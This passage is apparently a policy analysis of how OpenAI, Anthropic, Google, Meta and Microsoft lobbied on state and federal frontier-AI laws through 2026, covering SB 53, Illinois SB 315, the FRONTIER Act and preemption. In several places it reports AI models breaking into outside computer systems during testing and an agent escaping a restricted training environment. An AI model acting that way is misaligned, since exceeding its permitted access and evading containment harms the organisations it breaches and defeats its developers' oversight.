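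By 2026 Lehane was calling OpenAI's approach to the states "reverse federalism", according to Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026). Under this approach, large states rather than Congress set the national standard in practice by copying one another's law. Congress could later adopt the same text. Lehane told Politico that he had modelled the plan on data privacy, where technology lobbyists got nearly identical laws through many state legislatures. Privacy advocates mostly considered those laws a gift to the industry, particularly because people couldn't sue over violations.

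Developers can save money when states copy each other's laws. Suppose (with made-up numbers) that complying with one state's rules costs a developer $5 million a year. Complying with different rules in ten states could cost $50 million a year, while complying with ten copies of the same law might cost little more than $5 million. The extra spending doesn't improve safety if the additional rules only require the same information in other formats.

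The plan also discourages any state from being stricter than the others. In a July essay, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) warned states against "policy creep" and against carrying out highly technical reviews that federal experts would do better. A state that adds a duty then looks like the one causing the patchwork, even if the duty is a good idea. If enough states accept this reasoning, a company gets much of what it would want from preemption without Congress acting.

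### The two bills OpenAI backed in Illinois

In April 2026, Fortune (2026) and PPC Land (2026) reported that OpenAI was backing SB 3444, an Illinois bill that Senator Bill Cunningham had introduced in February. The bill would have protected AI developers from civil lawsuits over disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion of property damage. Tolomia (2026), in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*, reports that developers would qualify only if they had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports.

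SB 3444 would have protected developers only from the largest claims, which are also the ones most likely to bankrupt them. Suppose a developer carelessly, but not recklessly, misses a flaw in its safety tests, and someone then uses its model to poison a town's water. If 300 people died, their families couldn't win damages from the developer, but if ten died, the families could sue as before. Amodei had wanted liability to give companies a reason to write good plans, whereas under SB 3444 publishing reports would have helped a company avoid liability.

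Anthropic supported a different bill, SB 3261. It required developers to publish a plan covering safety and child protection, and made them liable if their models caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Experts told Fortune that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass because it was so weak.

Illinois enacted SB 315, which OpenAI had endorsed in mid-May, about a month after the reports about SB 3444. The House passed it unanimously and the Senate almost unanimously, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. It follows the California and New York laws but adds audits and stronger internal reporting for whistleblowers, and stops local governments from passing their own AI rules. It also restores the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, according to Particle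 News.

The next table shows which parts of SB 1047 were left out of SB 53 and which of those returned in Illinois's SB 315. "Not restored" means that law firms haven't highlighted the clause among the changes in SB 315.

| Clause | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (California law) | SB 315 (Illinois law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Must meet a standard of reasonable care | Company sets the content and must follow it | Much as in SB 53 |
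| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | Removed | Not restored |
| Ability to shut down models | Yes | Removed | Not restored |
| Checks on cloud customers | Yes | Removed | Not restored |
| Yearly independent audit | From 2026, against the law's own standard | Removed | From 2028, against the company's framework |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
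| Highest penalties | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Damages for catastrophes | The attorney general could seek them | Removed | Not restored |

The audits that later state laws brought back are weaker than those SB 1047 would have required. SB 1047's auditors would have assessed whether a company was taking reasonable care, so they could have criticised a bad plan, not only a failure to follow it.

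Even so, OpenAI's endorsement surprised Calvin. He told Politico he would have expected the company to lobby for a bill that copied the California and New York laws and left out audits. He described OpenAI's behaviour before Illinois as "extremely reactive and haphazard" and thought the endorsement looked more like a deliberate change of approach. In his July essay, Lehane listed audits among the core elements that states should copy, although only Illinois required them every year. Anthropic also welcomed the audits as an important step, according to StateScoop.

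### How far strategic accommodation explains the sequence

Strategic accommodation explains most of OpenAI's behaviour. The company opposed SB 1047 while a veto was still possible. When SB 53 looked likely to pass, it asked for an easier way to comply, and it endorsed the law only after losing the chance to stop it. It also backed a bill to limit its liability. This fits Lehane's view that these states were going to regulate anyway. Politico reports that a political network partly funded by OpenAI's president has spent over $1 million against the House candidacy of the RAISE Act's lead sponsor, which suggests that support for the final law didn't extend to the people who had wanted a stricter one.

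OpenAI's support for audits is harder to explain this way. TechNet was already fighting them in Illinois, so a company that merely tolerated regulation could have kept quiet and hoped TechNet would win. OpenAI may have supported audits to avoid something worse. SB 3261, the bill Anthropic preferred, would have made developers liable for harm to children, and New York's legislators had already shown interest in audits. But there is no sign that SB 3261 was close to passing, so this threat may have been small.

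Another reason Lehane gave Politico is that government oversight gives people confidence in AI, and fairly strong rules could help reverse growing public opposition to it. If so, OpenAI would benefit from the law itself, not only from avoiding a stricter one. An audit suits this purpose because people have little reason to trust a company that vouches for its own safety. The same motive would make OpenAI prefer audits that reassure the public over audits that might delay a release, and so far it has endorsed the milder kind.

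Accommodation explains Anthropic's behaviour less well. When Amodei wrote to Newsom in August 2024, the alternative to SB 1047 was a veto, not a stricter bill. A company that preferred no law could have withheld its support and left its competitors to oppose the bill, but Amodei told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic had also argued that private companies lack adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks, which is close to the argument that companies in a race need a common rule.

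Anthropic's record only partly fits that of a company trying to escape a race. Such a company should want inspections as well as penalties, but in 2024 Anthropic tried to limit the state's power to intervene before harm occurred. Two years later, it supported outside audits in Illinois. There was more experience to draw on by then, but Anthropic may also have found these audits easier to accept because the auditors check a company against its own framework.

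In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to toughen SB 53, which was already in force, by extending it to the monitoring of models during training. Accommodation also does not easily explain this request.

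## Why did AI developers ask for stricter rules in 2026?

OpenAI's August request was one of several that it and Anthropic made between June and November 2026 for rules on frontier models that go beyond any American law. Most of these requests supported an approach rather than a particular bill, so they were not endorsements. A company that supports an approach can still object to every bill that would put it into practice, which makes such requests easier to make than endorsements and weaker as evidence.

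### From June to November

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft. He wanted a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block or reverse the release of an unsafe model. Qualified outsiders would first test each large model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and the automation of AI research, which could make the other three worse.

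Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the framework that the company released with the essay, proposes rules for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold, if the developer earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development. Penalties would depend on worldwide revenue and grow with repeated violations. Even a 0.1% penalty would be $50 million for a company with $50 billion in revenue, whereas SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation.

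Amodei's main reason was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules would probably have missed the main ones, and Anthropic had concluded that transparency was the right approach then. This simplifies what happened, since in August 2024 he had told Governor Newsom that transparency alone wouldn't be enough. The June proposal partly returns to a position Anthropic had set aside when it endorsed SB 53.

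In late July, models that OpenAI was testing accessed outside computer systems without permission, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents days later. OpenAI disclosed its incident even though SB 53 did not require it to, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026).

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to close the gap. The amendment would require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. It would also require better security throughout a model's development. Its definition of an incident is narrow, since it wouldn't cover a model that damaged only its own developer's systems. But no other major developer had asked for changes to the law.

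On September 9, Lehane called for mandatory national rules, including common testing, independent assessment and incident reporting. He wanted developers to give prompt written notice to any organisation whose protected systems their models broke into. The rules would apply only to the "handful" of laboratories with the most capable models. In July he had warned states against "policy creep", but he now wrote that they should keep strengthening their requirements until Congress acted, and that harmonising state laws "does not mean freezing requirements in place".

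Three days later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and argued that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of AI, and he thought that more capable models behaving as badly as those in OpenAI's July incident could cause catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months. He proposed three steps:

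- Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with governments' help where competition law gets in the way.
- Democratic governments seek similar agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for its competitors. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably to the plan, according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

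On November 30, leaders of three developers spoke within hours of each other. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines five principles for a federal law, which are summarised in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or started using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models. The government could stop training and internal use as well as releases, whereas in June Amodei had asked only for power over deployment. He also wanted embedded evaluators at every frontier developer, a waiting period before a much more capable model could help build its successors, and a limit on the pace of the whole industry.

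In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before its models passed each limit. OpenAI would measure progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

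Google DeepMind was the least specific. Its chair, Demis Hassabis, endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI, according to *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Hardly anyone would publicly argue against human control, so we learn little from his endorsement about which rules Google would accept.

### Three California bills

Lehane's September statement also contained real endorsements. Besides SB 1119, the law on children and chatbots, OpenAI backed three California bills:

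- SB 813 would set up a process for designating independent organisations as qualified to assess AI risks.
- AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and would set rules for their independence and accountability.
- AB 1864 would make companies that sell synthetic DNA, or the machines that produce it, follow federal screening standards, so that it would be harder to order the parts of a dangerous virus.

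All three had passed the legislature and were waiting for Newsom's decision when OpenAI endorsed them. Lehane didn't say which of the four bills the company had not endorsed before. His explanation, a recent jump in capabilities, fits AB 1864 particularly well, because screening DNA orders matters more when models are better at biology.

None of the three bills puts its main duties on OpenAI. AB 1864 regulates DNA suppliers, and the other two regulate auditors. OpenAI could therefore support them with little direct burden on itself, as Apple could support the Kids Online Safety Act. There may be an indirect burden, because strict rules on auditors' independence would make it harder for a developer to find a lenient auditor. SB 813 also conflicts with OpenAI's stated preference for federal assessment. Lehane acknowledged this and wrote that California could help establish the system while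 Congress did nothing.

### What the five companies propose

Pielemeier and colleagues compared the main policy statements of five developers. The next table adds the later statements by Anthropic and OpenAI to their comparison.

| Company | Blocking releases | Audits | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The government could block releases and, since November, training and internal use | Outside evaluators publish reviews; others work inside the company | Test results, safety framework, regular risk reports, incidents |
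| OpenAI | A federal centre would test models; unclear whether it could stop a release | Independent audits under state laws, and independent assessment under a federal one | Safety framework, incident reports, notice to organisations that a model breaches |
| Google | Developers certify themselves to an industry-funded body that the government supervises | Yearly, by established audit firms, initially on whether the company followed its own process | Covers more kinds of risk than Anthropic's plan |
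| Microsoft (2023) | A new regulator licenses models and the data centres that train them | Outside testing as part of licensing | Yearly transparency reports, advance notice of large training runs |
| Meta | No review before release | None mentioned | Cooperation with law enforcement on security incidents; little on public reporting |

Suppose a developer has finished a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, and thinks its safeguards are good enough. Under Anthropic's plan, outsiders would test the model and the government could keep it off the market. Under Google's plan, the developer would certify that it had met the requirements and release the model. Under OpenAI's, a federal centre would test the model, but the company hasn't said what would happen after a bad result. The difference matters most when the developer is honest but wrong about its safeguards, because its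 certification wouldn't reveal the mistake.

Microsoft's position is the oldest. The company proposed licensing in a 2023 blueprint, so the events of 2026 can't explain why it took that position. The head of its AI division, Mustafa Suleyman, recently told Axios that "there is no path forward without regulation", but it's unclear from this whether Microsoft still wants licences.

Meta is the exception. It would give the government technical staff and partly trained models during training, which could help officials prepare. But it rejects any review before release, arguing that the United States could lose its lead if a release were delayed by even a month. In his August essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg argued more broadly that a balance of power is "the foundation of safety". He objected to the idea that AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power is safe.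 He wants to share superintelligence with "as many people and businesses as possible", according to CBS News' *5 takeaways from Zuckerberg's essay on his vision for superintelligence*.

Zuckerberg has a good argument against letting a few companies or officials keep the best models for themselves. The argument is weaker against testing, since a developer can still release a model to everyone once it has passed. A government could abuse the power to block releases, and Amodei agreed that the law would need protections against political favouritism. They still disagree about whether it is worse to delay a safe model or to release a dangerous one, which can't be recalled once people have downloaded it.

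### New capabilities and the July incidents

New capabilities best fit the timing of Anthropic's request. In June, Amodei asked for the power to block releases, after Mythos Preview but before the July incidents, an employee's resignation in September and the November elections. Those events cannot have caused the June proposal, though they may explain why he later asked for more. In September, Lehane also cited capabilities as a reason for both the national rules and the California bills.

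Meta is evidence against any simple version of this explanation. Zuckerberg expects superintelligence within a few years, so he is almost certainly aware of the progress that alarmed Amodei, yet he reached nearly the opposite conclusion about regulation. Perhaps new capabilities persuade a company to ask for rules only if its leaders already believe powerful AI is dangerous.

A desire for publicity doesn't fully explain why a company would ask for an agency that could take its main product off the market. Calling its models dangerously powerful does advertise them, and Amodei mentions that people accuse Anthropic of hype, but a company can get that publicity from a warning alone.

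The July incidents best explain OpenAI's August request. The request came about four weeks later and covered almost exactly what had gone wrong. A company probably would not have thought of regulating break-ins by models in training if none had happened. Amodei named OpenAI's incident as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down, and added that similar, less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic.

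But Meta had disclosed an incident too, and Zuckerberg's essay came out soon afterwards. The incidents also came too late to have started the wider movement towards regulation. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published on July 23, said that industry and the administration might soon agree on a regulator modelled on FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers. They would have needed more than a few days to get that close to an agreement.

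The amendment OpenAI requested would also burden it less than it might seem, because the company had already disclosed its own incident and promised to monitor its models more closely. The amendment would require competitors to do the same. The request may still be sincere, but a company that has just had an embarrassing failure has an obvious reason to want a rule that treats the failure as the industry's problem.

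### Staff, voters and courts

Developers depend on a small number of researchers who can easily find other jobs. In July, 1,134 staff at OpenAI and other developers signed an open letter, which Constantin lists among the calls that OpenAI's November proposal built on. Amodei's September essay appeared days after an employee quit over safety concerns, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). VandeHei and Allen write that by late November, many employees at both companies believed their most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones.

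Amodei thinks recruitment influences companies. He says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practices made them choose Anthropic. Those companies, he says, then become much more interested in the same practices. If he is right, staff can influence a company without resigning.

The September resignation is still a poor explanation for the essay that followed it. Amodei had been asking for binding rules since June, and Anthropic probably took more than a few days to work out a three-step plan that included a commitment to let outsiders work in its offices. The resignation may have brought the essay's publication forward. The effect of staff pressure is also hard to separate from that of new capabilities, because employees see new models first. If the same models alarm the researchers and the chief executive, both will ask for rules at about the same time,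 even if neither influences the other.

Public opinion is a better explanation for the November statements than for the earlier ones. Democrats won both chambers of Congress that month and take control in January. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy, told Stanton that voters had signaled they were "unhappy about AI", and a spokesperson for the Senate Democrats' leader promised to make AI a top priority. Proposing a law before legislators write a stricter one would be strategic accommodation.

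The threat of a strict federal law was still limited, because President Trump could veto it. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, argues on behalf of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that the likely veto favours light rules. If so, a developer that only wanted to avoid strict rules could have waited for the president to veto them.

Accommodation also doesn't explain the content of Amodei's proposals, since in June Anthropic asked for a power that went beyond the bills then before Congress. There are reasons to discount this request. Amodei's plan may not pass, and a company risks little by making an offer that nobody is likely to accept. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, although Altman had welcomed the September essay. Anthropic had also privately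 given congressional offices a milder draft bill, which leaked in October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, took the draft as a sign that Anthropic would settle for too little. The company's head of federal affairs replied that the text didn't include everything it wanted.

OpenAI's conduct is easier to reconcile with public opinion. In September, Lehane added a commercial reason to the one he had given Politico, writing that people and institutions won't adopt a technology they don't trust.

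A company that fears lawsuits should ask for rules it can also use as a defence in court. SB 3444, the Illinois bill that OpenAI backed in the spring, would have provided such a defence. But OpenAI's later requests don't fit this pattern. In his September statement, Lehane didn't ask for protection from liability, and victims of a break-in would learn whom to sue from the written notices he wants.

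The idea that developers wanted protection from lawsuits fits Anthropic's proposals even less well. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that regulation should not weaken existing liability and that compliance should not protect companies from lawsuits. A law could still help a careful developer indirectly, because a court might use its requirements to judge what counts as reasonable care. That benefit would be much smaller than the immunity OpenAI had sought.

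### Advantage over rivals

Karpf notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow down and is preparing to sell shares to the public. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because he thinks startups couldn't afford it. But Anthropic and OpenAI compete mostly with each other and with Google, not with startups, so the details of a slowdown could matter more to them than the cost of paperwork.

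Suppose we could measure capability in points. The leading developer has 130, its closest rival has 100, and each gains 10 a month, so the rival is three months behind. If a speed limit halves both rates, the gap is still 30 points, but the rival now needs six months to reach the leader's present level. A ceiling of 140 points shortens the lead instead. The leader reaches it in one month and has to wait there until it shows that it has the safeguards to continue. If that takes three months or more, the rival catches up.

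A leader who wanted an advantage should therefore prefer limits on the rate of progress, and a rival should prefer limits on the level of capability. Anthropic, which Karpf considers ahead of OpenAI, proposed the first kind, and OpenAI proposed the second. The match is suspicious, but it involves only two companies and could be a coincidence. Part of Amodei's plan also doesn't fit the pattern. His waiting period would apply to models with significantly greater capabilities, so it would probably delay the leader more often than a rival that was catching up.

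Both companies also say they slowed down voluntarily. OpenAI reports that in September it temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models, "at a real competitive cost", because an agent had escaped from a restricted training environment. Anthropic delayed training its next model from November to January. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its model weights, the files that contain a trained model. A company looking only for an advantage wouldn't give its rivals a head start of several weeks. Still, the delay also benefited Anthropic, because better security protects those files, which are among its most valuable property.

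AI developers asked for stricter rules more to escape a race than to win it. OpenAI argues that shared rules are needed so that cautious developers don't fall behind. Amodei wrote that even if most developers were careful, one that wasn't could put the public at risk, and that only a law could ensure that everyone complied. In 2024, Anthropic opposed letting the government enforce rules before any harm had occurred. It now wants inspectors inside every frontier developer and a government that can stop a training run, as one would expect of a company that doubts its rivals' promises.

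The race also helps explain Meta's refusal. Zuckerberg worries that a month's delay could let another country take the lead, and an American law wouldn't slow down Chinese developers. Amodei's answer is to combine domestic rules with tighter controls on chip exports to China, so his case for slowing down depends on those controls working.

Anthropic's voluntary steps are smaller than the ones it wants the law to require. It now waits 14 days after training a model before using that model for research on more capable ones. According to VandeHei and Allen, Amodei suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. The gap is consistent with Anthropic being willing to wait longer only if its competitors had to do the same.

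## What do AI developers want from a federal law?

Most of the stricter rules that Anthropic and OpenAI asked for in 2026 would have to come from Congress. Congress, unlike any state, can also preempt state laws, which would give companies one rulebook instead of as many as fifty. In the bargain now under discussion, companies would accept federal duties in return for preemption.

### What one rulebook is worth

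Preemption can save a developer money by ending duplicated paperwork, with no loss of protection for the public. It can also save money by lowering the standard the developer has to meet, and the public is then less protected.

Suppose, hypothetically, that complying with state laws costs a developer $12 million a year, including $3 million for duplicated paperwork. A federal law with the same requirements would cost $9 million and save the company $3 million. A weaker one that cost $2 million would save it $10 million. A stricter one that cost $30 million would leave it $18 million worse off, so it should prefer the state laws. But if it expected the states to tighten their laws until they cost $40 million, it should accept even the strict federal law.

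Ending duplicate requirements would probably save developers little at the moment, because the California, New York and Illinois laws follow much the same template, as OpenAI intended with its "reverse federalism". Unless the federal law is weaker than these three, preemption would benefit developers mainly by blocking future state laws.

The kind of preemption a company supports may therefore indicate its motives. A company that wants only a single set of rules should accept preemption by a federal law as strict as the strictest state law, while one that wants lighter rules will prefer preemption with federal duties that are weak, voluntary or missing.

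### Preemption with little in return

OpenAI's early request looks like an attempt to get lighter rules. In its March 2025 recommendations for the White House's AI Action Plan, OpenAI (2025) proposed a "voluntary partnership" between the federal government and companies, along with relief from burdensome state laws. Companies could have let federal experts test their models but would not have been legally required to. OpenAI argued that state laws could benefit China by burdening American developers. This argument is weakened by the fact that state laws also cover foreign companies that do business in the state, although they are harder to enforce against those companies.

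Congress then considered preempting state laws without setting a federal standard. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging the Senate to adopt the ban. The Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1.

Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were circulating similar language again by November. The White House also published a policy framework that would preempt state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in AGORA's database of AI policy documents.

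After the 99–1 vote, developers had little reason to expect preemption without giving something in return. They also had more to gain from a bargain as states passed laws on frontier models. In early 2025, a developer that blocked federal action would have faced no such laws, but by July 2026 it would have faced three.

### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and violations could cost up to $1 million a day. In exchange, the bill would preempt state regulation of AI model development for three years, though states could still regulate how people use the models.

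Trahan's office said the draft bill would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could still enforce the standards. But the draft does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a briefing by the law firm DLA Piper, also concludes that the draft could preempt all three laws. The draft would also have displaced a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, a requirement that has little to do with catastrophes.

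Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" and said the draft would turn the existing floor under state laws into a federal ceiling. Some conservatives also objected, including Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, who called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

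Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, argued that a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts". The draft arguably failed this test because it would have blocked state laws on any aspect of a model's development, while its main duties for developers dealt with catastrophic risk.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

On July 23 the six members of Congress behind the draft introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as SB 53. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) sorts these developers into three tiers by revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

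| Tier | Revenue and AI development spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework that meets federal minimums; yearly audit; regular risk reports on internal use; register with the government |
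| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside body, with a report at least every six months |

The spending test matters because some developers spend heavily long before they earn much. A startup that earned $100 million over three years and spent $2 billion on AI would need a framework and a yearly audit under this bill, but its revenue would be too low for SB 53's main duties to apply.

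The yearly audit resembles the one in Illinois, but the assessment for very large developers goes further. A licensed assessor judges whether the framework and the company's other precautions are good enough, much as SB 1047's auditors would have done. A model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, a standard that leaves a lot to the assessor's judgement. An assessor who expected a model to cure several diseases could accept a fairly large risk.

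If the assessor recommends changes, the company has 14 days to explain how it is responding, and the assessor then has a week to say whether that response is adequate. The company must also publish the assessment, with redactions for trade secrets and security. The bill doesn't set a separate penalty for ignoring the recommendations, although the Commerce Department could make some of them compulsory by regulation. Nobody could sue a licensed assessor over a catastrophe except for wilful misconduct. Unlike SB 3444 in Illinois, the bill gives the developer no such immunity.

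Developers would have 72 hours to report a serious incident to a new official in the Commerce Department, and 24 hours to alert law enforcement if the incident put people in imminent danger. The theft of a model would count as a serious incident even if nobody got hurt, unlike under SB 53. "Loss of control" of a model would also count. The bill doesn't define that phrase, but it would probably cover the July incidents. When the sponsors announced the bill, Representative Erin Houchin cited an AI system that had escaped its developer's testing environment that same week (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)).

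Most penalties are up to $1 million per violation, but each day counts as a new violation. A developer that broke its own framework for 60 days could owe $60 million.

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, after which the Secretary could renew it by showing that the danger remained. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day. But these orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on those grounds. A developer worried about improvised orders from the White House might value that limit.

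### What states could still do

The preemption clause in the FRONTIER Act is narrower than the June draft's, but it has no expiry date. It bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, and incident reporting. States could still protect minors, apply general laws such as consumer protection laws, and regulate the people and companies that use AI.

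States might argue that the word "new" lets them keep enforcing obligations they have already created. The sponsors clearly intend otherwise. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets.

As worded, the clause would block only state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports. A state could still pass some of the strictest parts of SB 1047, such as a duty to be able to shut down a model or a ban on releasing one that poses an unreasonable risk. Courts might read the clause more broadly, but a developer whose main fear was another SB 1047 would get better protection from the June draft, at least for three years.

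The clause would also stop states from imposing requirements on some developers that the bill exempts from them. For example, a frontier developer that has spent $900 million over three years falls below the "large" tier, so the bill wouldn't require it to publish a framework or hire an auditor, and no state could require either. The Commerce Department could exempt more developers by raising the revenue and spending thresholds, but it couldn't lower them without a new law.

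In most respects the FRONTIER Act is stricter than the state laws it would replace. A developer that cared only about its current costs should therefore oppose it. A developer that expects state laws to become stricter, or wants its competitors to face the same duties, has more reason to support it.

The House sent the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action as of September 9. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reported in September that lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI but might not do so quickly. After the November elections, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) argued that the new Congress could produce a federal standard, though the patchwork of state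 laws would persist.

### What OpenAI endorsed in September

On September 15, Lehane told lawmakers at a Washington roundtable that OpenAI supported the FRONTIER Act's requirement for independent audits. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, this was the first time the company had backed a federal mandate for outside assessment.

OpenAI supported only "parts" of the bill. Its support for audits doesn't commit it to the emergency orders, the 72-hour deadline or the preemption clause. It is also unclear how much auditing OpenAI accepted. The company is big enough to need both the yearly audit and the continuing assessment, and the assessment is much more demanding because an outsider could find the company's precautions inadequate. OpenAI's support that month for AB 1864, California's bill on synthetic DNA, was separate and isn't evidence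 of its position on the federal bill.

OpenAI's support for a binding federal duty is a real change from 2025, when it offered voluntary cooperation. That support is weaker evidence that OpenAI had lost interest in preemption, because the sponsors had already put a preemption clause in the bill. OpenAI could praise the popular duty and still get the unpopular preemption clause if the bill passed.

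### Anthropic's condition

Anthropic has stated its conditions for accepting preemption more precisely than OpenAI has. In its June framework, Anthropic opposed preemption unless Congress passed a law at least as strong as the framework. Even then, it wanted preemption to be "surgical", covering only the safety functions that the federal law performs and leaving states free to regulate matters such as child safety. The FRONTIER Act appeared seven weeks later, so we can compare it with the framework.

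| Subject | Anthropic's framework | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^25 operations | Above 10^26 operations |
| Companies with the main duties | High AI revenue or high AI spending | Must meet both a revenue test and a spending test |
| Power to stop a model | When it poses a significant risk of catastrophe | When a catastrophic risk is imminent |
| Penalties | Share of worldwide revenue, rising with repeated violations | Up to $1 million a day, or $10 million a day for defying an order |
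| State laws displaced | Only those on the same safety functions | Those on disclosure, audits and incident reports |

The bill meets Anthropic's condition fairly well on the scope of preemption but falls short on strength, particularly because the government couldn't block a dangerous model until the danger was imminent. Its penalties aren't clearly weaker, though. At $1 million a day, they would total $50 million after 50 days, or 0.1% of $50 billion in revenue.

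Anthropic passes the test for wanting one set of rules rather than lighter rules, because its condition is a federal law stricter than any state's. But Anthropic can easily hold to this condition while no bill comes close to meeting it. If Congress offers preemption with a somewhat weaker law, Anthropic will have to choose between its condition and a law that might pass.

### Google, Meta and Microsoft

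The other large developers have said less about what they would trade for preemption. If the *Financial Times* was right about their lobbying in 2025, all three wanted Congress to block state laws without replacing them. Their wider proposals give some idea of how they would react to the FRONTIER Act.

The FRONTIER Act's assessors would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry and disclose their funding sources. Google, which prefers an industry-funded body, would probably want to change those requirements. It might object less to the yearly audits, which resemble its own proposal.

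Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could normally release a model without waiting for approval. Meta's objection to reviews before release therefore applies mainly to the emergency orders and to assessors who might recommend holding a model back.

Microsoft's 2023 proposal to license models was stricter than the FRONTIER Act. That proposal is hard to reconcile with a campaign to ban state rules, unless Microsoft wanted only federal regulation.

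Google, Microsoft and xAI also agreed in May 2026 to let the Commerce Department test early versions of their models before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. OpenAI had proposed a similar voluntary partnership the year before. Accepting voluntary tests can show good faith, but it doesn't show that a company would accept a law requiring them.

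### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, two weeks after OpenAI backed federal audits, the White House offered developers a way to have audits without a law. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed a one-page agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Microsoft didn't sign it.

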